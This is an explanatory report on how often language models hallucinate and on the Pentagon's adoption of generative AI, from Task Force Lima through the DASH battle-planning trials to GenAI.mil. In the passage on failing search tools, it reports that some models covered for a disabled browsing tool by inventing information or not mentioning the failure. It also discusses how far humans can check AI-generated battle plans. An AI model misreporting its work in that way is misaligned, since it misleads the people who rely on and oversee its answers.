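| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | Biographies of notable people | On | 1.0% of claims wrong |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | On | 4.5% of claims wrong; 4.8% of answers with a major error |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 | Difficult factual questions | Off | 68% of answers right, about 22% wrong |
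| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | Package names in code | Apparently off | 3.63% to 5.02% of names invented |

Language models' biographies have become much more accurate since Min and colleagues found 42% of ChatGPT's claims unsupported, and Fisher's "few years" looks about right for this task. By the earlier formula, a five-detail biography from gpt-5-thinking would be fully correct about 83% of the time without search and 95% with it. The comparison with 2023 is only approximate, because OpenAI used another of its own models to check the claims. Notable people are also easier to write about than someone like a little-known militant. An error rate of 1% is still a thousand times the rate Martell wanted for the soldier's instructions, although that is a different task.

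Results on difficult questions show that how much a model knows is separate from how readily it guesses. When the AA-Omniscience test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the most accurate models were not the most reliable overall, because they guessed when they should have declined. In OpenAI's results on short questions without search, the small models o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini were right about equally often (24% and 22%), but o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%. The newer model mostly declined to answer when it did not know the answer. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to get right. Developers can therefore reduce hallucination, and the number of false answers users have to catch, without teaching a model more facts.

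OpenAI's more recent models have improved further. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor in ChatGPT on three sets of deliberately hard prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had reported mistakes. These results show that errors fell, but not how often an ordinary user meets one.

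Models have improved less at naming software packages. The best of the five models invented packages at about the same rate as the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%), though none of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026. This matters for Martell's suggestion that generated code is low-risk because somebody will compile it. An invented package normally causes an obvious failure, but if an attacker publishes malicious software under the invented name, the code may run.

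Kane and Chaudhry cite much worse figures from a benchmark called HalluLens, on which models hallucinated in roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries. They do not name the models, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular system the Pentagon now uses.

Search helps language models with facts, but their answers still need checking. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that search results made five Qwen3 models better at detecting and correcting hallucinations. The weaker models gained most, but even with search they could do worse than the best models did without it, partly because they made poor use of what they found. Search-enabled models have also fabricated web links, a problem examined in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

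A search tool can also fail, which seems especially likely on a military network with a poor connection. OpenAI tested how its models respond by disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. The older model o3 answered deceptively 61% of the time, for example by inventing information it could not look up, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the missing search tool about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

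## Task Force Lima and the military uses of generative AI

Three months after Martell said that generative AI scared him to death, the Pentagon assigned his office to find out where the military could safely use it. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). "Lima" is the radio alphabet's word for L, which stood for large language models, but the task force soon covered every kind of generative AI.

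Hicks wanted the task force to speed up promising projects and bring scattered research teams together. It also had to work out what changes in training, staffing and policy generative AI would require, educate users, and coordinate with companies, universities and other governments. It had to both promote the technology and look for its dangers. It could recommend policy, but other bodies in the department would decide.

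According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches ‘Task Force Lima’ to study generative AI for defense*, the task force had to deliver an assessment of possible uses by the second quarter of fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2024, and a plan for governance and oversight a quarter later. It had 18 months in total. Its commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, explained in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) that without a time limit the department might study the problem forever.

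Lugo, a supply officer with nearly 30 years in the Navy, had a core team of about 15 people and a wider network of close to 500 contacts. In DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, he described some of those contacts as only "watching from the bleachers".

### Collecting uses and setting standards

The task force began by asking people across the department what they wanted to do with generative AI. Anyone could enter a "use case" on a portal, and both junior enlisted troops and major commands did. Hicks announced more than 180 use cases in autumn 2023. William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, cited nearly 200, according to CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre. Lugo had close to 230 by March 2024.

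One project would use the military's many manuals to answer questions about personnel procedures. Hicks gave the examples of debugging software, summarising secret and public documents, and speeding up battle damage assessment (judging whether a strike destroyed its target). Lugo said the emphasis was on low-risk work, but a wrong damage assessment could leave a missile launcher in action.

Lugo's team then had to turn Martell's acceptability conditions into something the department could apply. It had to set criteria, such as how accurate a summary must be, and build a maturity model, which rates a particular system on an ability such as summarising. A unit could use a system if the system's rating met the criterion. The scheme saves effort because one rating for summarising could serve many offices, but that rating could also mislead them. A system that summarises personnel rules well may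 do badly on intelligence reports full of jargon and gaps, much as Project Maven's algorithms failed on images unlike the ones they had learned from.

Experiments such as GIDE IX, in March 2024, were supposed to provide the evidence. Staff from several combatant commands had to recommend quickly how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and the others worked without one. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the GIDE series, told CSIS that such tools looked promising for finding information and writing first drafts. The comparison was a sensible design, but he gave no scores, so it's unclear from his account how much the tool helped.

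The task force also drafted interim guidance within 30 days of its creation. Under it, existing rules still applied and a person was always accountable for work done with AI, so a commander could not blame OpenAI or Google for a bad report. The CDAO's leaders approved the guidance, but it was classified and few people saw it, which is a serious drawback for rules meant for ordinary users. Each service could set stricter rules, and the Space Force temporarily stopped its staff from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT.

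### The findings of December 2024

The task force closed in December 2024, about two months ahead of schedule. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* reported many opportunities in both operations and administration, but units were already having trouble expanding their trials. The reasons included hallucination, security weaknesses, the difficulty of explaining a model's answers and a shortage of good ways to test models.

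Other obstacles had little to do with the models. The department lacked skilled people and computing power. Its purchasing rules suited hardware rather than software, and its security approvals were too slow to keep up with changing threats. More study would not have removed these obstacles, so it was reasonable to close the task force and divide its work among permanent offices.

The CDAO recommended more trials, with test teams embedded in them, and plain-language guidance on what the tools could not do. It wanted to buy commercial models and limit its own research to military needs that companies did not meet. Until then, it recommended giving staff more access to the department's own experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so they would not paste sensitive material into public ones.

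After 16 months, acceptability criteria and test results, the part of the plan closest to Martell's thinking, were still the least visible. The public summary contains no criterion for any task and no test scores. The full report may have included them, but outsiders could not tell from the summary whether a particular model was ready for a particular job.

### Three levels of use

In September 2023, Breaking Defense had published *Beyond ChatGPT*, a more ambitious account of military uses. It drew on interviews with analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an independent American policy group. The byline is unconfirmed, but Freedberg is a plausible author because the article quotes remarks that Michael Groen made that spring, when Freedberg interviewed him.

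SCSP's analysts described three levels, from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. In content generation, the AI writes something from the data it has, such as a summary of secret intelligence reports. Chip Usher, a CIA veteran, even saw a use for its habit of making things up, which could supply false life stories for undercover agents.
2. In automated orchestration, the AI chooses among many databases and tools. Justin Lynch, a former Army officer, had worked in operations centres with access to hundreds of them and had time to learn only a few. A language model could find the right ones for a request.
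3. In agentic AI, the system carries out tasks under strict controls. It might send other AI programs to fill gaps in its information, or organise supply convoys.

The analysts would let AI draft a battle plan but not carry it out. Ylber Bajraktari, another SCSP adviser, said the technology was not ready for automated execution. Even if it were ready, Lynch's worry about misunderstood orders would remain. He called this the Thomas Becket problem, after the archbishop whom four knights murdered in 1170. King Henry II is supposed to have asked in exasperation who would rid him of the troublesome priest, and the knights took the question as an order. An AI might take a request to "eliminate" a problem even more literally.

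If the knights had first shown Henry a written plan, he could have stopped them. This is a good argument for having a human check a plan before it is carried out, and checking takes less time than writing the plan from scratch. But the checker has to know the subject, so Martell's objection to novices using these tools in place of experts applies here too.

The line between drafting and executing is also less clear than the interviews suggest, since an AI that organises a convoy affects the movement of actual trucks. SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* called generative AI a "cognitive co-pilot", but it also proposed a platform that could complete some tasks autonomously and foresaw AI orchestrating attacks or defences "with minimal human intervention". The rule is firm only for lethal force, which Lynch said must stay within Directive 3000.09 on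 autonomous weapons.

### DASH-2

Two years later, the Air Force used DASH-2, the second "Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming", to try out the division of labour that SCSP had recommended. Freedberg covered the result in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, September 2025), and a repost confirms his byline.

It took place over two weeks in July 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers each built a tool for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. The developers first watched battle managers do this without AI. They then tested their software in 45-minute simulations while the battle managers told them what was wrong, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The final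 runs compared people working alone with people using the tools.

Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI ten in about eight seconds. Freedberg worked out the rates:

10 plans ÷ 8 seconds = 1.25 plans per second

3 plans ÷ 960 seconds ≈ 0.0031 plans per second

1.25 ÷ 0.0031 ≈ 400

The 400 figure therefore compares the number of plans produced per second. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, from 960 seconds to eight. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came only 16 times faster and in 30 times the quantity. The two officers may have been describing different runs or measurements.

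Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. General Claude said the mistakes were subtle, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported his example of infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every check. The Air Force's own account, published by the Department of War as *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive and put the software's accuracy on a par with people's. The accounts can both be right, since people also produce plans that would fail. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund thought a single correction would have raised this above 90%.

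### The rematch in DASH-3

In January 2026 the Air Force published figures from DASH-3, held the previous autumn with Canadian and British participants. This time the tools had to plan whole courses of action, such as carrying out an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley gave the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
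| Task | Match a weapon system to a target | Plan a course of action |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time for AI | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Valid plans, people alone | No percentage published | 48% |
| Valid plans, AI | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but he qualified the comparison with human planners in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), whose byline is unconfirmed. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people, unlike the software, tended to forget. The company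 with the 97% score had also reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its tool could read them. Martell had always asked for this kind of data preparation, and it may account for much of the score.

DASH-3 was also a weak test for the mistake General Claude had described, because the simulation did not fully include weather and the organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons out of cloud. Henley published no scores for the other tools. Henley's later article, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (2026), describes a further DASH experiment without accuracy figures.

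### Can people check plans at that speed?

People cannot check everything these tools produce. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need at least 100 hours to review one tool's output. With three minutes per problem, that person could review only three solutions to each.

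The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager would presumably check only the few at the top. This makes the work feasible, but the ranking then determines which 297 plans nobody reads. A person can still reject a bad plan near the top but will not know about a better one further down, so the ranking needs testing as much as the plans do.

Checking also removes most of the AI's speed advantage. If a careful review of one plan takes five minutes, the AI's eight seconds hardly matter, and the whole process is about three times faster than the 16 minutes people needed, rather than 400 times. That is still a large gain in a battle, but a commander who has heard the 400 figure may see the five-minute review as the problem.

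The people in DASH-3 may also not be good judges of a machine's plans, because their own were valid less than half the time. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so they might do better as checkers, but the published results do not cover this. Major General Luke Cropsey, who managed the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested keeping the AI's tasks narrow enough for operators to sense what a reasonable answer looks like. Ordinary software could also reject some errors, such as choosing a sensor that does not suit the weather. Human checking looks workable for narrow tasks when trained staff have a few minutes to spare, but much less so for the complex, hurried problems where AI has the biggest advantage.

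### From trials to GenAI.mil

The CDAO had meanwhile moved its own trials to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which it created with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. According to the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the cell took its priorities from Task Force Lima's list of uses. These priorities included finance, personnel and software development, but also command and control, weapons development and uncrewed systems, so the department had gone well beyond the low-risk work that Lugo emphasised in 2023.

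On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the CDAO. He wanted to bring AI strategy, development and use under one official and deliver results faster. Jack Shanahan said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service cited the Defense Innovation Unit as a precedent. Senior officials had reportedly found that the unit lost influence by reporting to the same under secretary, and Congress later required its director to report to the secretary.

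Shanahan's fear that AI would lose priority has not come true so far. In December 2025, four months after the move, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial language models to about three million troops, civilian staff and contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to shut down NIPRGPT at the end of that month and use GenAI.mil instead.

Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 made GenAI.mil one of seven "pace-setting projects". Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to executing strikes. It therefore reaches the execution stage, which SCSP's analysts had ruled out, although AI can support a strike without controlling it. The other five projects were Enterprise Agents, for office work; Swarm Forge, for new ways of fighting with AI; Ender's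 Foundry, for simulation; Open Arsenal, for turning technical intelligence into weapons faster; and Project Grant, for deterrence.

GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the platform in February 2026. Users got access on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, became available the same day.

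Anthropic's Claude had been on the original list. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Anthropic wanted the contract to bar Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of national security systems. A district judge found this illegal in August 2026. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

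Use of the site grew very quickly. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 did so nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Mazol's total of 1.7 million may have been out of date, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had given almost the same number in July. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure above that total.

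Staff had also built 100,000 agents on the site by April 2026. Most presumably handle routine office work, but SCSP had expected its higher levels to need years of careful preparation.

### Did caution cost time?

The best evidence that the Pentagon was too slow is that well over a million people took up the tools within months of getting them. Many would probably have used them a year earlier. Task Force Lima also recognised that delay was risky, because staff without an approved chatbot might give sensitive data to a public one. SCSP had warned in 2023 that America's lead in the technology might not last.

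But the models of 2023 produced a false career history for Shanahan. That autumn, Hicks said most commercial systems were not mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles. Waiting kept the department from giving the worst versions to three million people. The delay is harder to defend for 2025, when models had improved and the task force had already recommended expanding access.

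Other evidence suggests that adoption has since moved faster than testing. ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns data security, not the accuracy of answers. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have spoken proudly of using the site to write reports to Congress. An invented figure in such a report could mislead Congress in its oversight of the department.

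In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, an Army War College commentary, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) warned against both neglecting the technology and believing its sellers. They examined Donovan, a generative AI system for the military, and found it weak at calculation and at reasoning about geography, both of which battle plans require.

The charge of haste is stronger for planning and intelligence than for travel forms and first drafts, where the user can usually see a mistake and little depends on it. The Pentagon now intends to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks, but limited computing power may complicate this. Cameron Stanley, the current CDAO, told the September 2026 conference that the department did not have enough computing power and should choose models of the right size for each job. A smaller model uses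 less but may know less or make more mistakes, so each substitution would need its own test.
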